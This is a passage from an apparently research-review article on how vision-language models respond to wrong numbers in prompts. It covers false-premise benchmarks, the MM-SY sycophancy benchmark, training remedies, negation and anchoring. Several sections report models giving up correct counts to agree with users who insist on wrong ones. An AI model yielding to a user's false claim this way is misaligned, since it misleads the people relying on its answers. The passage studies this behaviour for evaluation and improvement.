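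LLaVA-OneVision's detection precision looks good because it rarely labeled a premise false, but it missed about two thirds of the false premises. Qwen2.5-VL-7B did best among the untrained models, though it belongs to the same family as the model that extracted the premises and may share some of that model's mistakes.

The paper gives scores for each level but not for numerical attributes alone. On the perceptual level, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's coverage was 77.7% before training and 81.1% afterwards. Those figures combine numerical attributes with five other types of premise, so they don't show whether the model got better at noticing a wrong count.

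### Training a model to check the premise

Li and colleagues trained the model in the last row of the table in two stages. They first trained it on example responses that analyse the premise before answering. They then used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method also used to train the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

In GRPO, the model writes a group of answers to the same question, and each answer receives a reward. The method subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation. If two of four answers receive 1 and the other two receive 0, the average and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the first two score +1 and the others −1. Training then makes the answers with +1 more likely and those with −1 less likely, while a penalty keeps the model from changing too much from its starting version.

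The model earns separate rewards for the required format, the right answer, and coherent reasoning that supports its conclusion. Another language model judges the reasoning. The reasoning reward is meant to stop the model from reaching the right answer by luck or through an argument that contradicts it.

Coverage rose by 3.6 points, from 75.9% to 79.5%. By the calculation above, the model caught about 70% of the false premises instead of 64%, without rejecting more true ones. But the paper gives "±0.04" and "±0.03" after the two coverage figures without explaining them. If these are fractions, meaning 4 and 3 percentage points, the gain is no larger than the uncertainty. The paper also doesn't separate the effect of the reinforcement learning from that of the practice answers.

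The training and test questions come from the same automatic process, so the model may partly have learned to recognize machine-written false premises. Ribeiro and colleagues ran into this problem when they trained on generated questions and saw much smaller gains on questions written by people.

Other training has produced a much larger gain on a similar task. Kim, Jang and Kim (2026), in *Knowing What Not to Answer*, trained the two-billion-parameter InternVL3 on 1,300 examples, most of which combined a part the model should answer with a part it should correct or refuse. Its success rate on false premises inside longer questions rose from 10% to 82%. Here too, the training and test questions came from the same process, and the result covers false premises of every kind, not only wrong counts.

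### Whether newer benchmarks vary the number

That study also introduced KoNA, a benchmark that comes close to comparing questions about a number with questions that assume the same number. In its opening example, one question is "Are there four elephants visible in the enclosure?" and the other is what large object lies on the ground in front of the four elephants. The results below cover all the false premises in the benchmark. "With guidance" means the prompt told the model when to correct a premise, express uncertainty or refuse.

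| Model | Single question | Longer question | Single question, with guidance | Longer question, with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 63% | 14% | 72% | 18% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 78% | 38% | 86% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 88% | 40% | 89% | 57% |
| InternVL3-78B | 35% | 12% | 54% | 16% |

The longer questions are harder partly because the model must both correct the premise and answer the rest accurately. That can't explain the whole drop, because GPT-5 lost only 4 points on requests for harmful help and 10 on details hidden from view under the same two-part scoring. Models therefore seem much more likely to leave a false premise uncorrected when the user is asking about something else. The guidance helped GPT-5 little, although GPT-5 had written half of the questions.

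Kim and colleagues don't score counts separately, and each question changes one detail of the picture. *MMOOC*, a benchmark of more than 41,000 questions by Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), doesn't report counts separately either, but it usefully distinguishes false premises that make a question unanswerable from misleading ones that don't. "What colour are the four flowers?" still has an answer when there are three, so a model that refused would be less helpful than one that corrected the number and named the colour.

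In *MMOOC*, some models did badly both on questions they should have declined to answer and on questions they should have answered despite a misleading premise. On open questions, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 35 out of 100 on the first kind and 22 on the second, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 6.5 and 61.5. A strong tendency to answer could explain Gemini's scores, but not Claude's low scores on both kinds.

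None of these benchmarks varies the wrong number for the same picture. Neither do two other recent ones. Ma and colleagues wrote conversations with exactly one wrong description per picture, never about a count, and Deng and colleagues test 20 kinds of counting question without offering a wrong count. If a model accepts "five" for one picture and rejects "eight" for another, the benchmarks can't show whether the number or the picture made the difference. *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* tests several wrong numbers for each picture, so it can separate the effect of the number from that of the picture.

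Researchers could extend PhD in the same way with little extra work. Its process already ranks every wrong number from zero to nine for each photograph, then discards all but one. Asking models about all of them would show how often they accept a wrong number depending on the size of the error, for thousands of photographs and for counts that are too low as well as too high.

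## When a user insists on a wrong count

In nearly all the tests so far, the wrong number was in the first question or instruction. When a user instead objects after the model has answered, the conflict is hard to miss, because the conversation contains both the model's count and the user's explicit rejection of it.

### Counting questions in MM-SY

Li, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *Have the Vision-Language Models Lost Confidence?*, introduced MM-SY, the first sycophancy benchmark for vision-language models. It has 150 questions for each of ten tasks, one of which is counting. Each conversation has four steps:

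1. The user asks about a picture and offers four options, one of them right.
2. The model picks an option.
3. The user objects and asks for a particular wrong option.
4. The model answers again.

The user objects in one of three tones. In the "suggestive" tone, the user says the model's answer is worth considering and asks whether it has thought about another option. In the "euphemistic" tone, the user politely says that the answer may be wrong. In the "strong" tone, the user says the answer is completely wrong and orders the model to change it. The table shows how often each model gave up the right option.

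| Model | Counting, suggestive | Counting, euphemistic | Counting, strong | Ten-task average, suggestive | Ten-task average, euphemistic | Ten-task average, strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 34.7% | 58.7% | 81.3% | 30.9% | 30.6% | 56.8% |
| Gemini | 53.3% | 72.0% | 90.7% | 50.3% | 50.1% | 78.9% |
| InternLM-XComposer2-1.8B | 36.0% | 38.7% | 50.7% | 33.3% | 20.2% | 33.0% |
| InternLM-XComposer2-7B | 46.7% | 38.7% | 55.3% | 41.9% | 29.7% | 47.9% |
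| BLIP-2 | 61.3% | 50.7% | 48.0% | 46.2% | 34.7% | 33.9% |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | 75.3% | 65.3% | 78.0% | 63.9% | 63.7% | 70.3% |
| InstructBLIP | 80.7% | 32.7% | 98.0% | 87.0% | 25.7% | 93.7% |
| InternVL-1.5-2B | 82.0% | 85.3% | 94.0% | 75.6% | 66.8% | 98.1% |
| InternVL-1.5-26B | 93.3% | 89.3% | 76.7% | 95.8% | 89.6% | 86.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 99.3% | 96.0% | 92.7% | 99.4% | 94.6% | 89.7% |

With 150 questions, each counting rate has a margin of error of up to 8 points. GPT-4V's small gap in the suggestive tone could be chance, but its gaps of 28 and 25 points in the other two tones are too large to be chance. Once the user said the answer was wrong, GPT-4V and Gemini abandoned their answers much more often on counting questions than on the average task. In the published averages over models and tones, judging whether an object is present (69.8%) and counting (69.7%) had the highest rates of the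 ten tasks, and recognising objects had the lowest (55.2%).

Several models don't fit this pattern. InternVL-1.5-26B gave in slightly less on counting questions than on average in every tone. LLaVA-1.5 gave in on almost everything, which left little room for a difference between counting and its average. InstructBLIP gave in less on counting than on average in the suggestive tone, and the small InternVL did so in the strong tone. On counting questions, BLIP-2, LLaVA-1.5 and the larger InternVL gave in less as the tone became stronger.

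Li and colleagues compared two pairs of models and report that the larger models were more sycophantic, but the evidence for counting alone is weak. Averaged over the three tones, the sycophancy rate on counting questions rose from 41.8% to 46.9% between the two InternLM models and hardly changed between the two InternVL models (87.1% and 86.4%). When the user objected up to five times, the overall rate for the three models tested rose by less than 5 percentage points.

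These rates may overstate how often the models lost confidence. The strong tone contains an order, so a model that switches may be obeying it. The models may also have switched from some answers that they had not given themselves. LLaVA-1.5 switched in 99.4% of the suggestive conversations, although it answered only 84.7% of the first questions correctly. The researchers probably wrote the right answer into the conversation where the model would have given a wrong one.

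### Resisting pressure and accepting correction

A model that never changes its answer would have a perfect sycophancy score, but users could never correct it. Li and colleagues therefore measured two rates:

- Sycophancy rate = right first answers that the model gives up for the user's wrong one ÷ right first answers that the user challenges
- Correction rate = wrong first answers that the model replaces with the user's right one ÷ wrong first answers that the user challenges

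The gap between the rates at which a model accepts valid and wrong corrections is more informative than either rate alone, because it shows how much the model's response depends on whether the user is right. LLaVA-1.5 accepted 98.6% of valid corrections and 94.6% of wrong ones, a gap of only 4 points.

The researchers tried three remedies on this model. The first was a prompt telling the model that it is very confident and has the courage to stand up for what is right. The second was fine-tuning with 1,000 added conversations, some in which the model rejects a wrong objection and some in which it accepts a valid one. The third was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse replies. The 10,000 examples used for DPO also covered both wrong and valid objections.

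| Remedy | Sycophancy | Correction | Gap (calculated) | Sycophancy on counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.6% | 98.6% | 4.0 | 98.2% |
| Prompt | 86.8% | 88.2% | 1.4 | 92.0% |
| Fine-tuning | 25.4% | 42.1% | 16.7 | 17.3% |
| DPO | 5.4% | 1.7% | −3.7 | 9.1% |

The DPO model gave way least often, but it also refused 98% of valid corrections. It had apparently learned to keep its first answer whatever the user said, even though half of the training objective rewarded accepting corrections. Li and colleagues tried many training settings, but the model was always stubborn. Only fine-tuning clearly widened the gap. The prompt had little effect, just as the warning in MAD-Bench had little effect on wrong counts.

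The counting column comes from a more detailed table, whose ten tasks average 17.8% for the fine-tuned model, not the headline 25.4%. The paper gives no correction rates for counting, so we can't tell whether the fine-tuned model still accepted valid corrections when it had miscounted.

The best remedy depends on how often users are right. Suppose users challenge every answer, wrongly when the model is right and correctly when it is wrong. At the published rates, the original model would end up right about 20% of the time, the fine-tuned model 71% and the DPO model 80%. If users challenged only wrong answers, the order would reverse, with the original model right 99.8% of the time, the fine-tuned model 93% and the DPO model 85%.

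The researchers also tried strengthening attention to the image in the upper half of the network, without any training. Sycophancy fell to 64.4%, but correction also fell, to 67.0%, so the gap between them was no wider than before. The model became less responsive to users in general without getting better at judging whether they were right.

### Later attempts to avoid the trade-off

Pi, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Pointing to a Llama and Call it a Camel*, found the same problem with ordinary fine-tuning. They tried to train models to describe the picture in words, then consider whether the user's objection is misleading or correcting them, before answering.

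| Model | Training | Sycophancy | Correction | Gap (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | None added | 13.0% | 34.4% | 21.4 |
| | Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.6% | 6.2% | 5.6 |
| | Reflective tuning | 3.5% | 28.9% | 25.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | None added | 19.3% | 41.7% | 22.4 |
| | Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.6% | 2.2% | 1.6 |
| | Reflective tuning | 6.6% | 25.2% | 18.6 |

Reflective tuning kept most of Qwen2-VL's willingness to accept corrections. Without the step of considering the objection, the correction rate fell to 10.2%, so much of the benefit comes from that step. For LLaVA-1.5, the method was far better than ordinary fine-tuning but still narrowed the gap. The extra reasoning also increased the time to answer 1,200 questions from 2 minutes 9 seconds to 7 minutes 39 seconds.

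LLaVA-1.5 gave in to the user 95% of the time in MM-SY but only 19% of the time in the newer test by Pi and colleagues. That test uses yes-or-no questions, and in most cases the user adds "but I'm really not sure". A sycophancy rate therefore describes a model under one kind of pressure, and rates from different benchmarks aren't comparable. The newer test includes counting questions, but Pi and colleagues don't report sycophancy or correction for them separately.

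They also tested whether a model changes its answer more often when the image is less clear. Reducing the image to a quarter of its resolution raised the share of answers that Qwen2-VL-7B changed after a user gave an opinion from 11.0% to 12.2%. This fits the waterlily study's idea that low confidence makes a model follow the text, but the effect is small, and the measure includes changes from wrong answers to right ones.

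Stronger models may start with less of a trade-off between resisting wrong hints and accepting right ones. *PENDULUM* reports how often a wrong hint makes a right answer wrong and how often a right hint corrects a wrong answer, both as shares of all questions. The percentages here are instead shares of the baseline answers that were right and wrong, respectively, which makes them comparable with the figures above. Janus-Pro-7B lost about 48% of its right answers to wrong hints and corrected 46% of its wrong ones after right hints, so it followed both about equally. GPT-5 lost only about 7% and corrected 41%.

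GPT-5's figures need some caution because its published accuracy with wrong hints is identical to its baseline in all six picture categories, which looks like a copying error. Some of the questions involve counting, such as one with two bananas and a hint of four, but the results don't report these separately. The hints are part of the first question, so they test how a model reacts to a suggestion made before it has answered.

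### The same pressure before and after an answer

To test whether giving a first answer makes a model firmer, researchers need to add the same sentence to the original question and, separately, in a reply to the model's first answer. *Talked Out of the Truth* (Islam, Okuyama and colleagues, 2026) did this with five models that reason before they answer. It used questions about clocks, pathology images, mathematical figures and social stereotypes, and kept only those that a model answered correctly without pressure. The added sentence gave a wrong answer, for example after the words "The answer is". The table gives the average over five wordings.

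| Model | Adopted the wrong answer, pressure in the question | Adopted the wrong answer, pressure after an answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 43.4% | 44.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.1% | 51.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 17.0% | 23.6% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 59.6% | 54.5% |
| Grok 4.2 Reasoning | 36.9% | 10.8% |

Grok became much firmer once it had already answered, but Claude and Gemini became more likely to give in. How well a model resists a false premise therefore doesn't predict how it will respond to an objection, so a study of wrong counts would have to test both.

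Much of the increase came from the pathology questions, where Claude gave way in 95.5% of cases after it had answered. These were yes-or-no questions, and Claude first answered only 94 of the 150 correctly. If it guessed whenever it didn't know, about 56 of its guesses would have been right, along with the 56 that were wrong, so more than half of the 94 retained answers may have been luck. Giving up a lucky guess when someone disagrees is reasonable. Keeping only the questions a model first answers correctly works better for counting, where a guess is less likely to be right.

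More forceful wording didn't produce more agreement. The bare statement "The answer is…" drew the most, averaging 57.9% when it was part of the question, compared with only 24.0% for "I am absolutely convinced the answer is…". Inside a question, a bare statement may look like given information, but it also drew the most agreement as a reply. With three other versions of each wording, the bare statement still came first and a claim to be an expert second, though the order of the rest was less certain.

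### Giving way inside the reasoning

Islam and colleagues also examined the reasoning that the models wrote before answering. Three of the five models judged whether, in this reasoning, a model had used the user's claim as a reason to change its conclusion instead of checking the claim against the picture. Their judgements agreed with those of human readers about as well as the readers agreed with one another.

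The paper concludes that testing only the final answer is insufficient, but its figures only weakly support this. The rates for reasoning and for answers differed by an average of just 1.4 points when the pressure was in the question, and 0.8 points when it came after an answer. Claude was the model that most often reasoned towards the user's claim but still gave the right answer, and it did so in only 3.3% of cases.

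A further experiment gives better evidence that the reasoning matters. For three of the models, the researchers took questions where the model had given in to the user under all five wordings, replaced its reasoning with the correct reasoning it had written without pressure, and had it answer again with the user's claim still in place. This restored the correct answer to 79.2% of the mathematics questions but only 31.4% of the pathology questions. The mathematics result may partly reflect copying, since a correct derivation normally contains the answer.

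The clock questions are the closest to counting, because the model has to read a number from a picture. When the reasoning on these questions went wrong, the first error was nearly always in the description of the image, where the model reported the hands in a position that fit the user's claim. A model under pressure to find four flowers might likewise report seeing a fourth, as models did in the waterlily study, but that would not settle whether it still believed there were three. The evidence is thin, because each model had at most 17 clocks left after the filter and human readers often disagreed about where the reasoning first went wrong.

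### A wrong description repeated over ten turns

In real conversations, a user may ignore a correction and keep using the wrong description. The FPCO-Dialog benchmark tests this with 1,080 pictures. In each conversation, the user asks three questions with a correct description, then seven with the same false one, such as calling a train a bus. If the model corrects this after the fourth question, the user still calls the train a bus in the fifth.

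Over the seven false turns, Qwen-VL-Max corrected the user 69% of the time, Gemini 3.1 Pro 59%, GPT-4o 48%, GPT-5.4 29% and GPT-5 8%. The models almost never disputed a correct description, so the high rates don't come from a general tendency to disagree.

In 10 of the 20 models, the correction rate fell by more than 5 points between the first false turn and the last. GPT-5.4 went from 37% to 27%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash stayed at about 65%. Repetition can therefore make a model correct the user less often, although it had little effect on the answers in MM-SY. These results are compatible because a model that stops mentioning the mistake may still describe the picture correctly.

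GPT-5's low rate is striking because it was the model least swayed by wrong hints in *PENDULUM*. Those hints concerned what the question asked about. In FPCO-Dialog, the user asks about something other than the mistake, such as whether the bus is at a station, so the model can answer usefully without mentioning the mistake. Ma and colleagues therefore don't treat a missing correction as sycophancy. The model may also have missed the error.

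None of the false descriptions involves a number, but a conversation that keeps returning to "the four flowers" would fit the same design.

### Which number the user insists on

None of these studies tested different wrong counts on the same picture. In MM-SY, the user asks for one of three wrong options, but the paper doesn't report how far that option was from the true count, so its results don't distinguish a user who insisted on four flowers from one who insisted on nine.

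The clock questions in *Talked Out of the Truth* come closest to testing whether the size of the error matters. For most clocks, the researchers made the wrong time by swapping the hour and minute hands. For the others, they moved the hour by one or two, or the minutes by five or ten. The errors therefore ranged from five minutes to several hours, but each clock had only one wrong time, and the paper doesn't split the results by error size.

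The waterlily results can't fill this gap. In pictures with few objects, those models followed an instruction mainly when its number was one too high. Models might also accept an objection more readily when its number is one too high, since missing one flower is a more plausible mistake than missing five. But a user who objects also says outright that the model's count is wrong, and a model that gives up its count may then adopt any number the user offers.

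## Wrong numbers that are denied or only mentioned

An instruction to describe four flowers presents the number as true, and so does a user who insists there are four. A sentence can also deny the number, or mention it without making a claim about the count. Suppose a picture shows three dogs.

| What the user writes | Is it true? | A good answer | A revealing error |
|---|---|---|---|
| "There are not five dogs. How many are there?" | Yes | Three | "Five" |
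| "There are not three dogs. How many are there?" | No | Three, with a note that the statement is wrong | "Two" or "four" |
| "Aren't there five dogs?" | It suggests something false | No, there are three | "Yes" |

"There are not five dogs" is true, so a model that answers "five" has ignored the "not".

If a picture shows three dogs, the statement "There are not three dogs" rules out the right answer. A model that switches to "two" or "four" has followed the statement instead of the picture. If it still answers "three", it may have used the picture to reject the statement, or it may have ignored the "not". Testing "not five" as well helps to separate these explanations, because the answers of a model that ignores "not" should also shift towards five.

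"Aren't there five dogs?" is a leading question because, despite its negative form, it suggests that the user expects a yes. Comparing a model's answers to this question with its answers to "Are there five dogs?" would show how much the suggestion adds to the model's general tendency to say yes.

### An experiment that would test denied counts

There appears to be no published study that puts a denied count before a counting question and varies the number. Leading questions about counts seem to be untested too. A small experiment could cover the denials:

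1. Choose 200 pictures that the model counts correctly, half with two to four objects and half with five to nine. CountBench has enough for each model in the waterlily study.
2. Before asking "How many dogs are there in the image?", add a sentence containing a number *m*, which is N − 1, N, N + 1, N + 2 or N + 5.
3. Write that sentence in three versions: a denial ("There are not exactly five dogs in the image"), an assertion ("There are exactly five dogs in the image") and a bare mention ("This is photo number five").
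4. Record the count in each answer.

With the baseline question, each picture has 16 prompts and each model gives 3,200 answers. The word "exactly" matters when *m* is too low. Some people would call "There are not two dogs" false when there are three, because three dogs include two.

The effect of denying *m* would be:

Effect of denying *m* = share of answers giving *m* after the denial − share giving *m* after a sentence with no number

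For a wrong number, a positive effect means that denying the number made the model more likely to give it. For *m* = N, a negative effect means that the false denial made the model less likely to give the right answer. With 200 pictures, each share has a margin of error of at most 7 percentage points.

The spread across offered counts would be the share of pictures for which the model doesn't give the same answer after all four true denials. It should be zero, since none of the denials conflicts with the picture. Some answers change after any rewording, so the experimenter would also need to measure the spread across four unrelated sentences without numbers.

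The larger errors are useful because the model can give an answer between the true count and the wrong number. If a picture shows three objects and the model answers "four" after "not exactly five", the wrong number may have shifted its estimate without being copied. After "not exactly four", the same answer could come from copying or from a small shift. The models in *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* were less sure of their counts from five objects onward, so any effect might be larger in the second half of the pictures.

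### Negated questions about pictures

The nearest evidence with images comes from *NegVQA* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that negates the question itself. The researchers had GPT-4o insert a negation into questions from 20 existing datasets, so "Who wrote this book?" became "Who did not write this book?" Each question offered the original right answer and one random wrong answer, and the wrong answer now counted as correct. GPT-4o judged 7,379 of 9,018 questions suitable, and the researchers found 97 of a sample of 100 properly negated.

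Across 20 models, accuracy fell by an average of 29.7 points. The last column below estimates how often each model ignored the negation, assuming that it either handles the "not" perfectly or answers as if the word weren't there. The share ignored is (*a* − *n*) ÷ (2*a* − 1), where *a* is accuracy on the original questions and *n* is accuracy on the negated ones.

| Model | Original questions | Negated questions | "Not" ignored (calculated) |
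|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo-72B | 87.5% | 74.5% | 17% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 92.2% | 72.7% | 23% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 88.8% | 57.2% | 41% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 73.3% | 47.9% | 55% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 74.3% | 40.3% | 70% |

The paper names Qwen2-VL-72B as the best model, but Molmo-72B did slightly better on negated questions in the paper's results. The researchers answered 100 of the questions themselves and got 89% right. Most of their errors came from a lack of specialist knowledge.

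In some model families, accuracy on negated questions fell as the models grew and recovered only at the largest size. The proposed explanation is that a larger model is better at the original question, so it gives the wrong answer more often when it overlooks "not". This can't fully explain the drop, because Cambrian-13B did worse than Cambrian-8B on the negated questions (50.3% and 55.7%) even though it was no better on the original ones (83.6% and 83.8%).

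*NegVQA* doesn't report a separate score for counting questions or state whether it includes any. It probably includes a few, because one of its sources, VQAv2, has many "how many" questions. But a negated counting question would require the model to pick a number that is *not* the count, whereas adding "There are not five dogs" to an ordinary counting question leaves the right answer unchanged. The benchmark makes it plausible that a model would overlook the denial and answer "five", but it doesn't measure how often that happens.

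### What later work on negation adds

The models in *NegVQA* date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026. Some of the clearest progress since then is on models like CLIP, which score captions instead of writing answers. In one common test, from *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (2025), a model must choose the right caption from several that affirm or deny the presence of objects. *Negation Through Affirmation* (Pokhrel, Anvekar and Sheshappanavar, 2026) reports that the original CLIP chose correctly 6.8% of the time when the right caption contained only a denial, compared with 25% for random guessing.

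Pokhrel and colleagues' method splits a caption such as "a kitchen with no toaster" into two parts. It checks how well the picture matches "a kitchen", looks separately for a toaster, and lowers the score if it finds one. On everyday photographs, this raised the accuracy of one version of CLIP from 24.8% to 82.4%. But they explicitly exclude negated numbers, and the method would not easily extend to them, because finding dogs in a picture shows that "no dogs" is false but not whether "not five dogs" is true.

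Training data may explain part of the difficulty, since people rarely caption a photograph with what isn't in it. In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) searched image-text collections for words related to negation and counting, then checked samples by hand to estimate how many examples described something visible.

| Training data | Real examples of negation (estimated) | Real examples of counting (estimated) |
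|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B, used for OpenCLIP | 0.1% | 1.7% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 1.4% | 6.0% |
| Molmo | 3.2% | 16.8% |

A denied count combines negation and counting, so examples of it are presumably rarer than examples of either alone. Kamath and colleagues found that making CLIP models and their training data larger was unlikely to fix these weaknesses. Asking annotators specifically for such information worked better. However, they tested negation and counting separately. The negation test uses captions such as "a photo of a cup that is not red", and the counting test contains no negation.

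A model's ability to handle "not" may come largely from the language model it is built on. Two Molmo models with about 7 billion parameters, which differ mainly in their underlying language model, scored 55.3% and 38.6% on the negated questions in *NegVQA*. The amount of negation in the training data therefore can't be the only factor.

### Denials and prohibitions without pictures

Text-only studies use wording closer to that of a denied count. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) gave language models multiple-choice questions with the hint "A professor thinks the answer is not (X). What do you think?" The hint made both a Qwen model and a Gemma model less likely to choose X, and the effect was much larger for Qwen. Based on the published effect sizes, the hint would lower the probability of choosing X from 50% to about 5% for Qwen, and from 80% to about 41% for Gemma.

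These models didn't ignore the "not". If vision-language models react in the same way to an image of three dogs, "There are not five dogs" should be harmless, since five was already unlikely, while "There are not three dogs" could often make them abandon the correct count. *NegVQA* suggests the opposite. The difference may come from the type of prompt, since a professor's opinion is a hint about the answer, whereas a negated question changes which answer is correct.

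*How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) uses negated questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" Models sometimes answered "Madrid", and did so more often when they were more confident that Madrid was the capital. Similarly, a model that is very sure that an image shows three dogs might still answer "three" when the prompt falsely says there are not three. That answer would be right, but the model might have ignored the denial.

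Other studies test instructions not to use a word. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-7B often answers "Paris" when asked for the capital of France and told not to say "Paris". That instruction conflicts with the correct answer, whereas the model can simply agree with the statement "There are not five dogs".

Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, tested nine open language models, from GPT-2 Small to GPT-OSS-20B, on prompts of the form "do not mention X" followed by up to 1,024 tokens of other text. In most of the models, the forbidden word was more likely soon after the instruction than after the longest passages. The effect was strongest when the other text was about a related topic, and it was weak or absent in GPT-OSS-20B.

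This main measure compares short passages with long ones, both after the same instruction. The forbidden word has also just appeared in the prompt, so the result may come from the recent mention rather than the prohibition. The same could be true of a denied count, so the experiment above needs a version that only mentions the number. Mann and colleagues also found that 15 to 20 attention heads, mostly in the middle layers, accounted for at least 80% of the effect. In the waterlily study, many of the most influential heads were in the first layer.

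### Numbers that appear in the picture

A number can influence an estimate even when nobody claims it is the answer. Psychologists call this anchoring. For a vision-language model, the number may be on a sign or label in the picture itself.

*Don't Look at the Numbers* (Shalankin, 2026) tested this with image ratings instead of counting. The study took 700 street photographs from 14 cities and added the text "Rate this image as X/10", with X set to 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10. Six models with 4 to 8 billion parameters then rated each picture's visual appeal from 0 to 10. The added number accounted for 18% (Gemma-4-E4B) to 77% (Qwen3-VL-8B) of the variation in a model's ratings. Without step-by-step reasoning, Qwen3-VL-8B gave the added number as its rating every time that number was 2, 4, 6 or 8.

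But the added text is an instruction, so a model that obeys it isn't necessarily anchored. Shalankin tried other wordings on three of the models. "Score: X/10" had the strongest effect, and "Another person rated this X/10" generally had the weakest. A bare "X/10" is the closest to a number that is only mentioned, and it had no significant effect on Gemma-4-E4B. It still looks like a rating, though, so a street number on a house would be a purer test.

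Ratings also have no correct answer, so a model has no obvious reason to reject a suggested one. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied counting in images in *DecoyCount*. They collected 1,586 pictures that suggest a particular wrong count, which they call a decoy. In 214 of them, the decoy is a printed number, such as "24" on packaging that holds six bottles. The researchers asked six recent models how many objects there were, then repeated the question with a cue such as "Ignore numbers written in the image". The table covers only the pictures with printed numbers.

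| Model | Gave the decoy, plain question | Gave the decoy, with cue | Gain in accuracy from the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.9% | 13.6% | 17.0 points |
| GPT-6 Astra | 39.6% | 12.3% | 23.2 points |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 54.2% | 25.9% | 17.0 points |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 56.4% | 27.9% | 23.4 points |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 72.0% | 25.7% | 38.0 points |
| Kimi K3 | 84.3% | 55.0% | 24.3 points |

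Rates for ordinary pictures with numbers in them should be far lower than these. The researchers kept a picture only if Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.6 Flash all miscounted the objects in it and at least one of them gave a decoy as its answer. They also edited or generated some pictures to create the conflict. The results show that strong models can make this mistake, but not how often they make it in normal use.

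The effect of the cue is more informative because the picture stays the same. Telling GPT-6 Astra to count carefully raised its accuracy on these pictures from 52.5% to 64.2%, and the cue that mentioned printed numbers raised it to 75.7%. About half of the gain didn't depend on mentioning printed numbers. Gemini 3.8 Flash showed a similar pattern. So the models could often count the objects but gave the printed number unless prompted to count.

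A printed number can also be real evidence. A package marked "24" may well have held 24 bottles, and "How many bottles are there?" could refer to all of them. Changing "are there" to "are visible" raised Gemini 3.8 Flash's accuracy from 27% to 47% on a slightly larger set of these pictures, so some of the apparent errors may come from reading the question differently. *DecoyCount* also doesn't test different printed numbers with the same objects, so it can't show whether "7" on the packaging would mislead a model more than "24".

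A model can even repeat a number that the prompt gives only as an example. *Anchored, Not Graded* (2026) asked models to estimate the slant of a surface from its texture, which involves no counting. Moondream gave the prompt's example value, −23°, as its estimate. The particular value did not affect other models. Counting tests that illustrate the answer format with a number, as Guo and colleagues did with 7, could have the same problem.

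### Numbers in text-only estimates

In Yang's proofreading study, which involves counting but no images, GPT-5.4 repeated the overstated total in the prompt for all 123 passages. The study doesn't test anchoring in the strict sense, because its prompts assert the wrong total. Yang notes that the design can't separate anchoring from imitation or from following an instruction.

Telling GPT-5.4 the correct number of errors in a proofreading task raised its score for matching that number from 0.58 to 0.99 out of 1, but its score for finding the right errors stayed at about 0.20. A study of pictures could run into the same problem. If a prompt correctly mentions three dogs and the model answers "three", it may have repeated the number without finding the dogs. Asking the model to point to each dog would be a better check.

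Owusu and Feldman (2026) studied anchoring in numerical estimates, again without images. According to *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026), they found that models could resist an anchor when they were confident but wrong, and remained susceptible when they were accurate but had low confidence. Resistance therefore depended on how strongly a model favoured its answer rather than on whether the answer was right.

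This supports the idea that, at least for text, a wrong number is less likely to change a model's count when the model is confident. It also implies that a confident model may keep a wrong count even when the question mentions the right one. To test that with pictures, researchers would need to include images the model miscounts, which the waterlily study left out, and mention the true count as well as wrong ones.

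## When the wrong number is the one everybody expects

A wrong number can come from a model's training, even if it appears in neither the question nor the picture. If a photograph shows a dog with five legs and a model answers "four", it is probably relying on its training data, where dogs nearly always had four legs. The flowers in the waterlily study had no usual number, so the bias towards a particular wrong count came from the prompt.

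The wrong number in a question can also be the one a model would expect from memory, as in "Does this dog have four legs?" In "Does this dog have six legs?", only the question suggests the number. To find out whether an expected wrong number misleads models more than an unexpected one, researchers first need to know how often models give the expected number when the question doesn't mention it.

### Familiar things with one detail changed

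VLMBias, which Vo and colleagues presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, measures this with altered pictures of familiar things. It includes 23 birds with three legs and 68 mammals with five. Other pictures show logos with an extra stripe or circle, flags with an extra or missing star or stripe, and game boards with an extra or missing row. The researchers checked the generated pictures by hand and rejected unclear ones.

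For the animals, the three questions are:

- "How many legs does this animal have?"
- "Count the legs of this animal."
- "Is this an animal with 4 legs?"

The first two are neutral. The third names the usual count, so the right answer for a five-legged animal is no.

Vo and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, all from the first half of 2025. On unaltered pictures, every model identified the subject and gave the right count every time. The table shows their average results on the altered pictures.

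| Task | Right answer | Usual answer |
|---|---|---|
| Animal legs | 2.12% | 94.14% |
| Parts of logos | 6.13% | 92.99% |
| Stars and stripes on flags | 9.25% | 88.92% |
| Chess pieces | 26.25% | 67.92% |
| Rows and columns of game boards | 2.26% | 93.45% |
| Marks in one cell of a patterned grid | 22.44% | 43.45% |
| Optical illusions | 50.87% | 49.05% |
| Average | 17.05% | 75.70% |

The published average of 17.05% is described as counting accuracy, but it includes the optical illusions, which are yes-or-no questions that a model could get right half the time by guessing. Without them, the average is about 11%. The patterned grids also differ from the other tasks, because the "usual" number there comes from the neighbouring cells rather than from memory.

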